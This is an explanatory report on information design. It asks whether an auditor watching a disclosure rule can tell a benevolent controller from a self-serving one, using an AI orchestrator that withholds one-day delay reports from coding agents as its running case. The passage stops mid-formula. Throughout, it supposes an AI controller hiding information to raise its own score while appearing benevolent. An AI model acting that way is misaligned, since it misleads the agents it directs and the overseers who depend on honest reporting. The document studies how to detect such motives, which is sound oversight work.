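# Observational equivalence of benevolent and self-serving information controllers

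## The controller, the receivers and what an observer can see

An information controller is any party that decides what other agents get to learn. Examples include a government that licenses newspapers, a bank regulator choosing how much of a stress test to publish, and an AI system that briefs other AI systems. A controller may withhold information because everyone affected does better that way, or because it gains while the others lose. Both motives can lead to the same rule about what to disclose, in which case someone who sees only the rule cannot tell which motive produced it. Economists call two explanations observationally equivalent when they fit the observations equally well.

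Suppose an AI orchestrator, a model that splits a job among other AI agents and directs their work, runs a team of coding agents that all depend on one shared component. Every evening, a testing agent reports whether the component is on schedule, a day late, a week late or stalled. The orchestrator follows a fixed rule. It sends the team the same message, "carry on", when the component is on schedule or a day late, and forwards the report when the component is a week late or stalled. The team therefore never sees a report of a one-day delay. An auditor can read the rule but nothing else.

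The orchestrator could follow this rule for either of two reasons. Agents who hear of a one-day slip may start building their own substitutes for the component, and the substitutes may clash and harm the project more than the slip did. Or the orchestrator's score may depend on how many agents keep working without interruption, in which case it would hide the slip whatever that did to the project.

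In any team of agents, somebody has to make choices of this kind. Sub-agents work from different prompts, tools and reasoning traces, as *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) points out, and what one learns does not automatically reach the rest. Limiting what agents know can also help them, so the benign explanation may be true. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models in small markets, changing only what each agent learned about the others. In a double auction, where three buyers and three sellers each submitted a single price simultaneously, Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the traders ranked, but 64.1% when they knew everyone's exact values and costs. In a two-resource trading game, however, learning exact values raised the result for Claude Sonnet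 5 agents from 72.1% to 85.6%. The auditor therefore needs to know how these particular receivers respond to information before accepting or dismissing the benign explanation.

### The persuasion model

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, set out the standard model. Everyone shares a prior belief $\mu_0$ about an unknown state of the world $\omega$. A receiver chooses an action $a$, which gives her a payoff $u(a,\omega)$ and the controller a payoff $v(a,\omega)$. The controller's policy $\pi$ sets the probability $\pi(s\mid\omega)$ of sending each message $s$ in each state $\omega$. In the running case, $\omega$ is the component's grade, $a$ is either carrying on or building a substitute, and the auditor would like to know $v$.

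The controller commits to the policy $\pi$ before the state occurs. Once the state occurs, $\pi$ generates a message. The receiver, who knows $\pi$, updates her belief by Bayes's rule and chooses the action she expects to be best for her. The controller can influence her only through her beliefs. It cannot pay her or change her payoffs in any other way, and it cannot distort or conceal a message once $\pi$ has generated it.

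Commitment is a strong assumption. Kamenica and Gentzkow illustrate it with a prosecutor who may choose what to investigate but must by law report the full result. An orchestrator whose forwarding rule is fixed in code comes fairly close to this kind of commitment. The controller need not know the state, a point Bergemann and Morris (2019) stress in *Information Design*, which extends the model to many receivers. For example, a doctor can choose a diagnostic test without knowing what the patient has. An orchestrator that filters reports without reading them therefore still counts as a controller.

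The assumption that receivers know the rule can also fail. In *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025), receivers learn the rule by counting how often each message turned out to come with each state. The controller then does worse than in the standard model, but the upper bound on its loss shrinks over the rounds. The bound is looser when the rule uses many messages or leaves receivers close to the point where they would switch actions. A controller facing such receivers therefore has a reason to use few messages, each calling for a clearly different action, whether it is benevolent or self-serving.

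Bayesian receivers put a hard limit on what any controller can do to their beliefs. Write $\mu_s$ for the posterior, the receiver's belief after message $s$, and $P(s)$ for the overall probability of that message. Then for every state $\omega$

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\mu_s(\omega)=\mu_0(\omega).$$

The posteriors, weighted by the probability of each message, average to the prior. By Bayes's rule, $P(s)\,\mu_s(\omega)$ is the probability that state $\omega$ occurs and message $s$ is sent. Some message is always sent, so summing over messages gives the probability of $\omega$. In the running case, "carry on" rules out the two worst grades, which makes the team more confident than it was that afternoon. Forwarded reports must then make it less confident, and the two shifts cancel exactly when weighted by how often each occurs. No rule can therefore reassure the team every evening. If the orchestrator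 sent "carry on" whatever the report contained, the team would learn nothing from the message and stay at its prior.

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only limit, since every spread of posteriors that averages to the prior comes from some policy. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) traces the result to an older "splitting lemma" of Aumann and Maschler. So choosing what to reveal means choosing how to spread out the receivers' beliefs. Sending the same message in different states, as the orchestrator does for the two best grades, is called pooling. It keeps beliefs closer together than full disclosure would.

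The model allows one more simplification. If two messages lead a receiver to the same action, the controller can merge them and she will still take that action, so a policy for one receiver boils down to a recommended action in each state. She is willing to follow the recommendation $a$ if, after working out what it implies about the state, she finds no alternative $a'$ that is better for her:

$$\sum_\omega \mu_0(\omega)\,\pi(a\mid\omega)\,\bigl[u(a,\omega)-u(a',\omega)\bigr]\ \ge\ 0 .$$

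Bergemann and Morris call this condition obedience. An agent told to "carry on" does so because, given the rule, it expects that action to serve its own interests best, not out of loyalty.

Whitmeyer (2026) proves in *What it is to Obey* that, with several receivers and uncertainty about the state, the simplification is safe in general only for a designer who assumes that the receivers will settle on the equilibrium she likes best. In an equilibrium, each agent's action is the best reply to the others'. The proof uses games in which bare recommendations leave two agents unsure of their roles, which lets them coordinate on a worse equilibrium. Telling them their roles as well removes that equilibrium. A designer may therefore give a full briefing to prevent miscoordination, so an auditor should be slow to read it as a sign of candour.

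The controller's payoff $v$ appears in neither formula. Bergemann and Morris likewise observe that, in their own examples, the set of outcomes a designer can bring about does not depend on what the designer wants. Preferences matter only afterwards, when the controller picks the policy with the highest expected $v$. A benevolent and a self-serving controller facing the same receivers therefore choose from the same set, and anything the rule reveals about motive comes from which option the controller chose.

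### Which objectives fit an observed policy

The environment, $E$, is everything that shapes the best policy except the controller's objective. It includes the prior, the receivers' payoffs, the side effects of their actions on others, the controller's private stake (what it stands to gain from each action) and the way actions lead to outcomes. Whitmeyer's definition also includes the designer's utility, but this report leaves that out of the environment because it is the unknown.

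Let $K(E,\pi)$ be the set of all objectives that make the policy $\pi$ optimal in $E$, meaning that $\pi$ does at least as well on them as every other policy on the menu. The notation comes from *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016). Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent maximises from its behaviour, for instance a driver's priorities from the driving. The same idea applies to any optimisation problem, and *Inverse Optimization* (2021) calls the corresponding set the inverse-feasible set.

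Expected payoff is linear in $v$, so each rival policy adds one linear inequality that $v$ must satisfy. Therefore, if total welfare and private gain both lie in $K(E,\pi)$, so does every weighted mixture of them. An auditor who cannot distinguish the two extremes also cannot determine the welfare weight, which is the share of the objective placed on others' welfare rather than on the controller's own payoff.

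The set also always contains a constant objective, which values every outcome equally, because a controller with no preferences could have picked any rule, including this one. Amin and Singh note that further observation can never rule this objective out, and they ask only that a method identify agents who prefer some outcomes to others.

Further observation does help with the rest. Suppose the auditor sees the orchestrator's rule on a second project where substitutes no longer clash. Provided that the objective has stayed the same, it must now explain both rules, so it lies in

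$$K(E_1,\pi_1)\cap K(E_2,\pi_2).$$

Each new environment can rule out more objectives but can never restore one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, show that the same holds for imperfect agents if the observer knows a limit on how far each falls short of optimal behaviour. They also show that a new agent's behaviour is sure to shrink the set of possible objectives if the agent spends enough time, relative to that limit, in situations that no earlier agent visited.

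Two objectives are observationally equivalent in a set of environments if each makes the observed policies optimal there, so both remain in the intersection. Identification means narrowing the remaining objectives to one, or to a set whose members don't differ in any way that matters. Both terms come from econometrics. Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, describes identification as a question about what one could learn if one knew the whole population behind the data, so it doesn't depend on sample size. The auditor would learn nothing new about the objective from a thousand more evenings under the same rule in the same environment.

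Lewbel also stresses that identification always requires a model. The auditor's model is that the orchestrator picks the best policy for its objective, given a prior that the auditor knows. If the orchestrator has a different belief about how often the component runs late, the auditor will compute the wrong set.

How far an auditor needs to narrow the list of candidates depends on the use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that ambiguity does no harm when all the remaining candidates lead to the same result in the application. An auditor can accept a long list if they only want to predict the orchestrator's rule on the same project next month, but not if they are about to let it run a different project with different stakes.

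Economists have an older approach to the same problem, called revealed preference, which tests whether a set of choices fits any stable objective and then tries to recover that objective. In persuasion, the choices may be the receivers'. *Revealed Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) develops a test of whether a receiver's behaviour is consistent with persuasion by some sender, without assuming anything about what the sender wants. Jakobsen (2024), in *Revealed Persuasion*, shows how receivers' choices can identify every parameter of the model. So even an auditor who never sees the rule might find evidence of the orchestrator's motive in what the team does.

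### Three strengths of equivalence

Controllers can be equivalent in the weak sense that their policies share a form. The orchestrator's rule is an instance of upper censorship, which reveals the bad states one by one and pools the good ones above a cutoff. *On Monotone Persuasion* (2024) studies policies that pool only neighbouring states, and proves that upper censorship is the best of them for any s-shaped objective. Such an objective is convex over low states, which favours telling them apart, and concave over high states, which favours pooling them. Many selfish and unselfish objectives are s-shaped, so an observer can infer little about motive from the form. The cutoff, however, depends on the objective. A self-serving orchestrator might pool "a week late" with the good grades where a benevolent one would stop at "a day late". An auditor told only that the orchestrator "withholds minor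 delays" would miss this difference, but could catch it by reading the exact rule.

If the cutoffs coincide, both objectives lie in $K(E,\pi)$ and the controllers are equivalent in that one environment, with identical rules. With four grades there are only a few places to put a cutoff, so each cutoff must result from a wide range of objectives. The auditor in the running case faces this kind of equivalence and can try to distinguish the controllers by changing the environment and checking whether their policies differ.

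Amin and Singh call two rewards behaviourally equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment. They prove that, in their setting, this happens only when one reward is the other multiplied by a positive number, with a constant added. For example, an agent's optimal behaviour is the same whether its reward is counted in dollars or cents. They treat such a pair as one set of incentives written in two ways, so an auditor has no reason to tell them apart.

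Total welfare and private gain are not normally related like that, so a suitable environment might separate them. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives conditions under which observing agents in different environments determines the reward up to a constant. But an auditor can arrange only a small part of the class of all environments. If the orchestrator's score rises and falls with the project's success on every job the auditor can set up, the two motives will produce the same behavior on all of them.

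### What "benevolent" leaves open

Once the auditor knows the controller's stake, the self-serving hypothesis is fairly definite, but the benevolent one is less so because it doesn't specify whose welfare counts or how much. The orchestrator could be looking after the agents it directs, the client who ordered the software or the people who will use it, and the best rule for one group may not be the best for another.

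Even with the group settled, two controllers with different goals can both reasonably be called benevolent. Erdogan and colleagues include a bargaining game in which a buyer and a seller divide a fixed surplus, so every agreement produces the same total gains. They score outcomes by a version of the Nash product, which multiplies the two sides' gains and is highest at an even split. If two disclosure rules produce equally many agreements, but one leads to lopsided deals and the other to fair ones, a controller that cares only about total gains would be indifferent between them, while one that cares about balance would prefer the second.

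*Persuasion and Welfare* (2021) proves that an information policy is efficient, meaning that no other policy would make every type of person affected better off, exactly when a planner maximising weighted welfare would choose it under some set of weights. If the auditor accepts any weights, then "the orchestrator is benevolent" rules out only inefficient policies, and a self-serving orchestrator whose rule happens to be efficient will pass. To test for benevolence, the auditor has to fix the weights before looking at the rule.

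## Why a welfare-maximising controller would withhold information

The case against the orchestrator starts with a single receiver who shares the controller's goals exactly. Telling her less cannot help her, because she can ignore whatever she hears. If the controller withholds something she could have used, its goals probably differ from hers.

### When extra information cannot hurt

The precise version of this argument is a theorem about experiments, meaning any sources of evidence about the state. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one experiment more informative than another if it lets a decision-maker achieve every pattern of expected losses that the other allows, whatever she has to decide. He proved that a report is more informative than any noisy copy of it. Someone with the full report can add the noise herself, so she can do anything the noisy copy would let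 her do. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) shows the converse, that new information expands the ways she can match actions to states only if her old information was a noisy copy of the new.

For a controller whose payoff $v$ equals the receiver's payoff $u$, the theorem gives

$$\sum_\omega \mu_0(\omega)\,\max_a u(a,\omega)\ \ \ge\ \ \sum_s P(s)\,\max_a\sum_\omega \mu_s(\omega)\,u(a,\omega).$$

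On the left side, she knows the state and picks the best action for it, while on the right she has to pick one action per message. The two sides are equal if, for each message, a single action is best in all the states that lead to it. Otherwise the policy leaves her worse off than if she knew the state, and a controller that shared her goal would have disclosed more.

Suppose the orchestrator directed just one coding agent, which cared only about the project. If carrying on is the best response to both a one-day delay and no delay, pooling the two grades does no harm, and the auditor learns nothing from it. If the agent would have done better to build a substitute, pooling hurts the project, and total welfare is no longer in $K(E,\pi)$.

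In this benchmark, even the amount of restriction can indicate how much the controller cares about welfare. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2022), in *Censorship as optimal persuasion*, study a receiver who can accept a proposal of unknown value $\omega$ by giving up a private alternative worth $r$. The sender gets $1+\rho(\omega-r)$ if she accepts, where $\rho$ is the weight on her welfare. A sender that cared only about her welfare would reveal everything. Under a mild condition on the distribution of $r$, the sender reveals less as $\rho$ falls, which in their application to the media means a government bans more outlets. But the government also bans more when public opinion moves in its favour, so an auditor can't infer $\rho$ from the number of banned outlets without knowing public opinion.

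The inequality requires a single receiver who shares the controller's goal, can use information without effort or expense, and cares only about what happens, not about what she believes. If any of these conditions fails, a benevolent controller may have a reason to withhold information.

### Insurance and safe deposits

People can't insure against something once everyone knows whether it will happen. Suppose a season is equally likely to be wet or dry. One farmer will harvest 200 units of corn if it is wet and 80 if it is dry, and another farmer the reverse. If they agree to share their harvests before anyone knows the weather, each can secure 140 units. If a forecaster announces the weather first, the farmer who will have the good harvest no longer has a reason to share, so before the announcement each farmer faces an even chance of ending up with 200 or 80. With logarithmic utility, that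 gamble is worth about as much as a guaranteed 126 units, so each farmer would give up about 13 units to prevent the announcement.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed that risk-averse traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the state of the world before the market opens, because the announcement would prevent them from insuring against it. Once people have traded to the positions they want, the announcement does no such harm. The argument also weakens if people can act on the news, for instance by planting a different crop, because the extra output must then be weighed against the lost insurance. A controller that gives this reason for withholding information should therefore be able to point to trades that people have yet to make.

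An insider has a different reason to stay silent. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, everyone owns the same claims to future corn, and a public forecast is worth nothing to them because they all end up consuming what they already had. But one person who learns the state privately can sell claims that only he knows to be worthless. This raises his expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, and speculating before the news comes out raises it to 10.88. After taking his position, he wants the news published because it moves prices in his favour. So a corrupt forecaster and a benevolent one may both stay silent while the market is open and publish afterwards, and the auditor would have to look at the forecaster's own trades to tell which one it was.

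*Banks as Secret Keepers* (Dang, Gorton and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to deposits. To illustrate its model with numbers that fit its assumptions, suppose a saver has 11 units and puts 6 into a project that pays off two periods later with probability 0.9 and otherwise returns nothing. After one period she urgently needs 7 but has only 5 left. A second saver then arrives with 11 and could cover the gap. In a capital market, expert newcomers can work out whether the project will fail. If it will, nobody buys the first saver's claim and she has only her 5.

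A bank that keeps the project's file secret can pay the first saver 7 whether the project is going to succeed or fail. The newcomer deposits 11 and later receives 9 if the project fails and about 11.22 if it succeeds. This averages 11, so she does not lose from secrecy in expectation. She would still gain by learning the outcome in advance, because she could stay away if the project is going to fail. That would save her 2 units with probability 0.1, so the arrangement works only if inspecting the project costs her at least 0.2. If it costs less, the bank has to lend less or promise the first saver less.

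The argument for secrecy is strongest for assets that are safe and hard to evaluate, so an auditor can check whether a bank's assets fit that description. A bank that is secretive about risky loans that outsiders could easily assess needs another justification. A banker concealing losses to keep a job would also talk about protecting depositors, but Dang and colleagues leave bankers' misconduct out of their model. They also assume that the bank itself can't interpret the details it hides, so their argument doesn't cover managers who know from the file that a loan will fail.

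### Getting people to try the less promising option

If everyone sees the latest results, they may all choose the option that currently looks best and never find out whether another is better. *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) studies a planner that faces this problem. People arrive one at a time, choose once between two options, and care only about their own reward. Each option's reward is fixed but unknown until someone tries it.

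In their example, the first option's reward $R_1$ is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 5, and the second's, $R_2$, anywhere between −5 and 5. The averages are 2 and 0, so the first person takes the first option. Under full disclosure, the second person takes the second option only if $R_1$ is negative, which happens one time in six. Otherwise, he and everyone after him stay with the first option, even though the second option's reward could be as high as 5.

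Suppose the planner instead hides $R_1$ and recommends the second option whenever $R_1$ is at most 1. The person who gets this recommendation infers that $R_1$ averages 0, the same as the untried option, so he is willing to follow it. The planner now gets its test one time in three. From the third person on it can do more, because someone told to take the second option doesn't know whether he is the tester or whether an earlier test went well. With $m_2$ for the average of $R_2$, he complies if

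$$\mathbb E\bigl[(R_2-R_1)\,\mathbf 1_{\text{tested and better}}\bigr]\ \ge\ \mathbb E\bigl[(R_1-m_2)\,\mathbf 1_{\text{he is the tester}}\bigr].$$

The left side is what he gains from earlier tests, and the right side is what he loses by being a test himself. Kremer and colleagues prove that only a limited number of people ever have to explore, however long the queue, so as the queue grows, the average loss compared with a planner that could give orders shrinks to zero. Hiding people's places in the queue also helps. If each person knows nothing about his place, he expects the average reward, which is what the planner maximises, so the conflict disappears.

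Kremer and colleagues compare the travel site TripAdvisor to a benevolent planner because it earns money from advertising and draws the most visitors by serving the average customer well. That inference is only as strong as the link between revenue and customers' welfare. A site that sold places in its rankings would have just as much reason to keep its formula secret, and could describe a sponsored hotel as one that needed more reviews. But in their model one trial reveals an option's reward, so once guests have tried both hotels, the best policy recommends the better one to everybody. A site that keeps recommending the worse one after that isn't exploring. If reviews are noisy, the site may need more trials, but its recommendations should still follow the results.

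### Receivers who affect one another

In the running case, each agent weighs only its own delay and ignores the clashes that its substitute would cause, so accurate news of a short slip can leave the whole project worse off. Congestion works the same way, because a clear road fills up when every driver hears about it. So do bank runs, in which each withdrawal leaves less for the remaining depositors. Dang and colleagues do not model runs, but the harm to other depositors would give a benevolent regulator a separate reason for secrecy. Voting is another case, since the result binds everyone. *Public Persuasion in Elections* (Sun, Schram and Sloof, 2022) finds that full disclosure is generally not best for voters' welfare.

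An orchestrator paid for uninterrupted work would also cite the clashes as a reason to withhold information. If the clashes matter, then on comparable projects where agents did hear of one-day delays, the damage from clashing substitutes should measurably exceed the time the substitutes saved. The excuse would fail if the agents worked on separate components and could not get in one another's way.

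Receivers can also affect one another through information alone. Sato and Shimizu (2026) show in *Value of Information in Social Learning* that Blackwell's ranking does not hold when agents act in turn and each sees what earlier agents did but not what they knew. The following numbers satisfy the conditions of their example. Two agents decide in turn whether to build on a component that is equally likely to be sound or broken. Building gains 32 points if the component is sound and loses 68 if it is broken, while waiting scores zero. Each agent gets its own test result. A sharp test certifies a sound component 80% of the time, flags a broken one 90% of the time and otherwise gives an unclear result. A blunter test differs only in certifying a sound component 50% of the time.

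With the sharp test, the first agent builds only if it gets a certificate, and expects 12.8 points. With the blunter test, an unclear result usually comes from a sound component, so the agent builds in that case too and expects 12.6 points. The second agent gains because the first agent's decision to wait now can only mean that the component was broken, whereas after the sharp test it could also mean that the result was unclear. The second agent's expected score rises from 15.36 to 15.66, and the total for the pair rises from 28.16 to 28.26.

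A controller that maximises the total would therefore pick the less informative test. So would a controller rewarded for keeping agents building, since the first agent builds 55% of the time under that test instead of 40%. But the benevolent controller has a reason to pick it only because the second agent can't see the first agent's result. Sato and Shimizu note that if agents could see earlier signals, the more informative source would always be more valuable. Their argument therefore doesn't justify an orchestrator that picks the less informative test when it could forward the results without any downside.

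### Receivers with limited attention

In Blackwell's model, the receiver processes all information without effort. A real receiver may skim a long report and miss the part that matters, so a controller might improve her decision by shortening the report. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) shows that full information is always best when there is only one issue, but that with several issues a controller may do better by withholding some information so that the receiver attends to the rest.

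The same economists work out how to withhold in *Optimal Attention Management* (2020). They imagine a teacher preparing a student for an exam in which the right answer $\theta$ to each question is true (1), uncertain (0) or false (−1). The student may give any answer $a$ between −1 and 1 and scores $4-(a-\theta)^2$. Learning costs him $\kappa$ times the squared distance between his old and new beliefs. Given a suitably compact set of messages, he pays full attention if, for each pair $s$ and $s'$ that lead to neighbouring answers,

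$$|a_s-a_{s'}|\ \ge\ \sqrt{\kappa}\;\lVert\mu_s-\mu_{s'}\rVert .$$

The student draws a distinction only if it changes his answer enough to justify the effort. Suppose the three answers are equally common and $\kappa=0.6$. If the teacher reveals everything, this condition fails. The student learns just enough to lean towards true or false, and his average score is 3.78. Now suppose the teacher presents about one in fifteen of the true answers, and the same share of the false ones, as uncertain. The student still answers 0 when told "uncertain", but his belief in that case is now closer to his beliefs in the other two, so telling the three apart takes less effort. He pays full attention and averages 3.96.

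The teacher in this model counts the student's score but not his effort. If she weighed both as he does, she would have no reason to interfere, because he already makes the trade-off she would choose. So only a controller that is benevolent about the quality of decisions can give this reason for withholding information, and an auditor who includes effort in welfare should reject it.

A benevolent controller can also withhold information because the receiver's attention is limited. *Designing Disclosure for an Inattentive Audience*, a UCLA Economics summary, describes a sender, such as an online retailer, that wants the receiver to decide well. If the receiver is fully attentive, the sender tells her everything. If paying attention takes effort, the sender gives her full information about intermediate states but withholds some about extreme states, where a correct decision matters most and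 withholding looks worst.

A retailer that wants to sell more could leave out the same details and blame its customers' short attention spans. It could also exploit their inattention by disclosing a defect among pages of irrelevant facts. An auditor can test whether inattention justifies the shorter report by giving some receivers the full one. If it does, they should skip parts of the full report and make worse decisions than those who got the short version. The theory doesn't support shortening a report that concerns only one issue.

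### Receivers who are better off not knowing

Some information hurts the person who has it, even if she uses it perfectly. Someone at risk of an untreatable disease may not want to know whether she will get it. Her payoff then includes a term $\psi(\mu_s)$ for how she feels about her beliefs. Posteriors must average to the prior, so if some possible news is bad, other possible news must be good. Secrecy benefits her on average only if the bad news would hurt her more than the good news would comfort her, which is the case if $\psi$ is concave. A hospital that wants to hide its mistakes might also claim to be sparing its patients. If the claim is true, patients who know what kind of news they would get should turn it down even when it is free.

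A welfare-maximising controller may also withhold information when the receiver lacks self-control and would use it in a way she would have wanted to prevent. A writer who hears that her deadline is flexible may put off work she had planned to finish this week. Not telling her helps her keep to her plan. An employer that wants the work sooner would also not tell her. The two cases differ in whether the writer, if asked before the temptation arose, would choose not to be told.

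### When restriction counts as evidence

Withholding information that the receivers could have used is, by itself, a reason to doubt the controller's benevolence only where none of these conditions holds. Where one does hold, and is strong enough to justify the particular omission, a benevolent controller would have withheld the information too. This may be true of the orchestrator, so an auditor can't infer its motive from its silence about one-day delays until someone has measured how much harm the clashes cause.

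## One policy that is best for both controllers

Even an auditor who has measured the side effects and knows every payoff in the environment cannot always tell a benevolent controller from a self-serving one, because both may choose the same rule. A simple numerical example with two states shows how this happens.

### The joining example

An orchestrator decides what to tell a group of agents about a job that each may join. An agent that joins gets +1 in the good state and −1 in the bad state, and an agent that stays out gets 0. The prior probability of the good state is 0.3. An agent joins if its posterior probability of the good state is at least 0.5, assuming it joins when indifferent.

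Each agent that joins creates a benefit worth $e=1.5$ to others, perhaps by producing test results that they can reuse. An outsider, such as the company offering the job, also pays the orchestrator a fee $f$ for each agent that joins. The agents ignore both effects when they choose, and the fee does not count towards welfare.

A benevolent orchestrator counts both the joiner's own payoff and the external benefit, so one more joiner is worth 2.5 to it in the good state and 0.5 in the bad state. To a self-serving orchestrator, one more joiner is worth $f$ in either state. Both want every agent to join every time. Neither can achieve this by always recommending the job, because the agents would then keep their prior of 0.3 and stay out.

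Let $p_G$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of recommending the job in the good and the bad state. No agent's return from joining depends on what the others do, so it is enough to solve the problem for one agent. It obeys the recommendation if

$$0.3\,p_G\ \ge\ 0.7\,p_B .$$

Expected welfare is $0.75\,p_G+0.35\,p_B$, and expected fees are $f(0.3\,p_G+0.7\,p_B)$. Both increase with $p_G$ and $p_B$. Each orchestrator therefore sets $p_G=1$, which also loosens the constraint as far as possible, and then raises $p_B$ until the agent is only just willing to obey, at $p_B=3/7$. Out of 100 such jobs, 30 are good and 70 are bad. The orchestrator recommends all 30 good jobs and 30 of the bad ones, so when an agent hears "join", the job is equally likely to be good or bad.

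| Policy | Share joining | Joiners' private gain | External benefit | Welfare | Fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.3f |
| Recommend all good jobs and 3/7 of bad ones | 60% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.6f |

The agents' private gain from the job falls from 0.30 to 0, which is what they would have earned without any information. The benevolent orchestrator causes exactly the same loss as the self-serving one, so an auditor cannot infer exploitation from the agents' earnings alone. Whether the agents are worse off overall depends on who receives the external benefit. If the agents in the group share it equally, each averages 0.90 instead of 0.75 and would choose the restriction in advance. If it goes to people outside the group, the agents lose 0.30 and those people gain 0.45.

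The numbers match a well-known example from Kamenica and Gentzkow, in which a prosecutor faces a judge who believes that a defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and the prosecutor wants a conviction. By choosing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, the prosecutor gets convictions 60% of the time. The judge is then right in 70% of cases, the same as if she acquitted everybody. A benevolent prosecutor would not choose this investigation, because nothing in the example makes convicting an innocent person worthwhile for society. The joining example adds an external benefit that makes joining in the bad state worthwhile for society.

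The set $K(E,\pi)$ of objectives that fit the orchestrator's rule is easy to work out here. Suppose a controller gains $v_G$ from one more joiner in the good state and $v_B$ from one more in the bad state, compared with the agent staying out. Its expected payoff is linear in $p_G$ and $p_B$, and the policies that agents will obey form a triangle whose corners are the three rows of the table. A linear payoff always reaches its maximum at a corner, so the rule is optimal if it does at least as well as full disclosure and silence. These comparisons give

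$$v_B\ge 0\qquad\text{and}\qquad v_G+v_B\ge 0 .$$

Welfare has $(v_G,v_B)=(2.5,\,0.5)$ and the fee has $(f,f)$, so both pass easily, and the welfare weight could be anything from 0 to 1.

The rule excludes some objectives. A controller that cared only about the joiners' own earnings would have $(1,-1)$, which fails the first condition, and would disclose everything. The auditor can therefore conclude that this orchestrator wants something besides the joiners' earnings. But some malicious objectives remain. A controller that wanted the agents to lose money would have $(-1,1)$, which only just satisfies both conditions. It could do no better than leave them at zero, because agents who understand the rule will not accept a bet that loses on average. With even a tiny fee, this spiteful controller strictly prefers the same rule as the benevolent one.

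### Mixed motives and the censorship cutoff

With only two states and identical agents, the best rule is a corner solution, and moderate changes in the objective do not change it. The overlap might disappear if the controller could adjust its policy gradually. The censorship model of Kolotilin and colleagues allows such adjustment because the state $\omega$ can take any value between 0 and 1 and receivers' alternatives $r$ differ. In this model, a controller with weight $\rho$ on the receiver's welfare gets $1+\rho(\omega-r)$ from an acceptance. The controller could be a partly benevolent government, or a recommender system that cares about both producers and consumers.

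A receiver accepts if $r$ is no higher than $m$, the value she expects after hearing the message. If $G$ is the distribution of $r$ and $g$ its density, the controller's expected payoff is

$$V(m)=G(m)+\rho\int_0^m G(r)\,dr .$$

The first term is the probability that she accepts, and the integral is her expected gain from being able to do so. Convexity favours revealing two states because the controller then gets the average of $V$ at those states, whereas pooling gives it $V$ at their average. The second derivative is

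$$V''(m)=g(m)\left[\frac{g'(m)}{g(m)}+\rho\right].$$

A density is log-concave if its logarithm is concave, which means that $g'/g$ never rises. The uniform, normal and exponential densities are all log-concave. The bracket can then change sign at most once, from positive to negative. Changing $\rho$ moves the point where this happens, but $V$ is still convex up to that point and concave beyond it. Kolotilin and colleagues use this to prove that upper censorship, which reveals low states and pools high ones, is optimal for every $\rho$ and every prior. They also prove a converse, that if $g$ is not log-concave, upper censorship is not optimal for some combination of $\rho$ and prior.

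In this setting, the form of the policy gives no evidence about $\rho$, but the cutoff may. If the controller raises the cutoff slightly, it loses some acceptances in the newly revealed states, because receivers no longer confuse them with better states. But the average of the remaining pool rises, so receivers who hear the pooled message accept more often. At the best cutoff between 0 and 1, these effects cancel. A controller with a higher $\rho$ also values the receiver's gain from better information, so it chooses a higher cutoff and reveals more.

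For example, let the state be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the density of alternatives be $g(r)=1.5-r$, so that low alternatives are more common than high ones. The best cutoff is then

$$\omega^*=1.75-\frac{1.5}{\rho}\qquad\text{for }\ \tfrac{6}{7}\le\rho\le 2 .$$

The cutoff is 0.25 for $\rho=1$, 0.5 for $\rho=1.2$ and 0.75 for $\rho=1.5$. An auditor who knows the environment and sees one of these cutoffs can solve for $\rho$. But every controller with $\rho$ between 0 and 6/7 reveals nothing, and every controller with $\rho$ above 2 reveals everything. An auditor who sees a controller reveal nothing learns only that $\rho$ is no higher than 6/7, so the controller could still give the receiver's payoff almost as much weight as an acceptance.

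The intermediate cutoffs disappear if the alternatives have an exponential density, for which $g'(r)/g(r)=-\lambda$ everywhere. In that case the controller's payoff becomes

$$V(m)=g(0)\,m+(\rho-\lambda)\int_0^m G(r)\,dr .$$

The average of $m$ equals the prior mean under every policy, so the first term does not affect the choice. The controller therefore maximizes the receiver's own gain multiplied by $\rho-\lambda$. If $\rho$ is greater than $\lambda$, it discloses everything, as if it cared only about her. If $\rho$ is smaller, it discloses nothing, as if it wanted to harm her as much as possible. At $\rho=\lambda$, it is indifferent among all policies.

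Suppose that $\lambda=2$ and the state is again uniform. Silence leads to acceptance 73% of the time and gives the receiver an average gain of 0.213. Full disclosure lowers acceptance to 66% and raises her average gain to 0.250. Acceptance falls by two units for each unit she gains, so a controller with $\rho=1.9$ slightly prefers silence. It puts about two-thirds of its total weight on the receiver, yet it chooses the same policy as a controller that puts no weight on her.

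Full disclosure can be just as ambiguous. If $\lambda$ is negative, high alternatives are more common than low ones, and most receivers will accept only if they hear very good news. Even a controller with $\rho=0$ then discloses everything, because this wins the most acceptances. An auditor who took full disclosure as a sign of benevolence would be wrong about this controller.

### Private benefit or side effect

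One ambiguity remains even when the auditor can work out $\rho$ exactly. In the media application of Kolotilin and colleagues, each outlet has a standard $c$ and endorses the government if the state is at least $c$, but criticises it otherwise. If the government bans every outlet whose standard exceeds the cutoff, citizens who see all the remaining outlets endorse it learn only that the state lies above the cutoff. If the government could choose its bans after seeing the state, citizens would infer the state from its choice.

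The government's payoff is

$$B(\bar a)+\rho\int_0^1 u(a_r,\omega,r)\,g(r)\,dr ,$$

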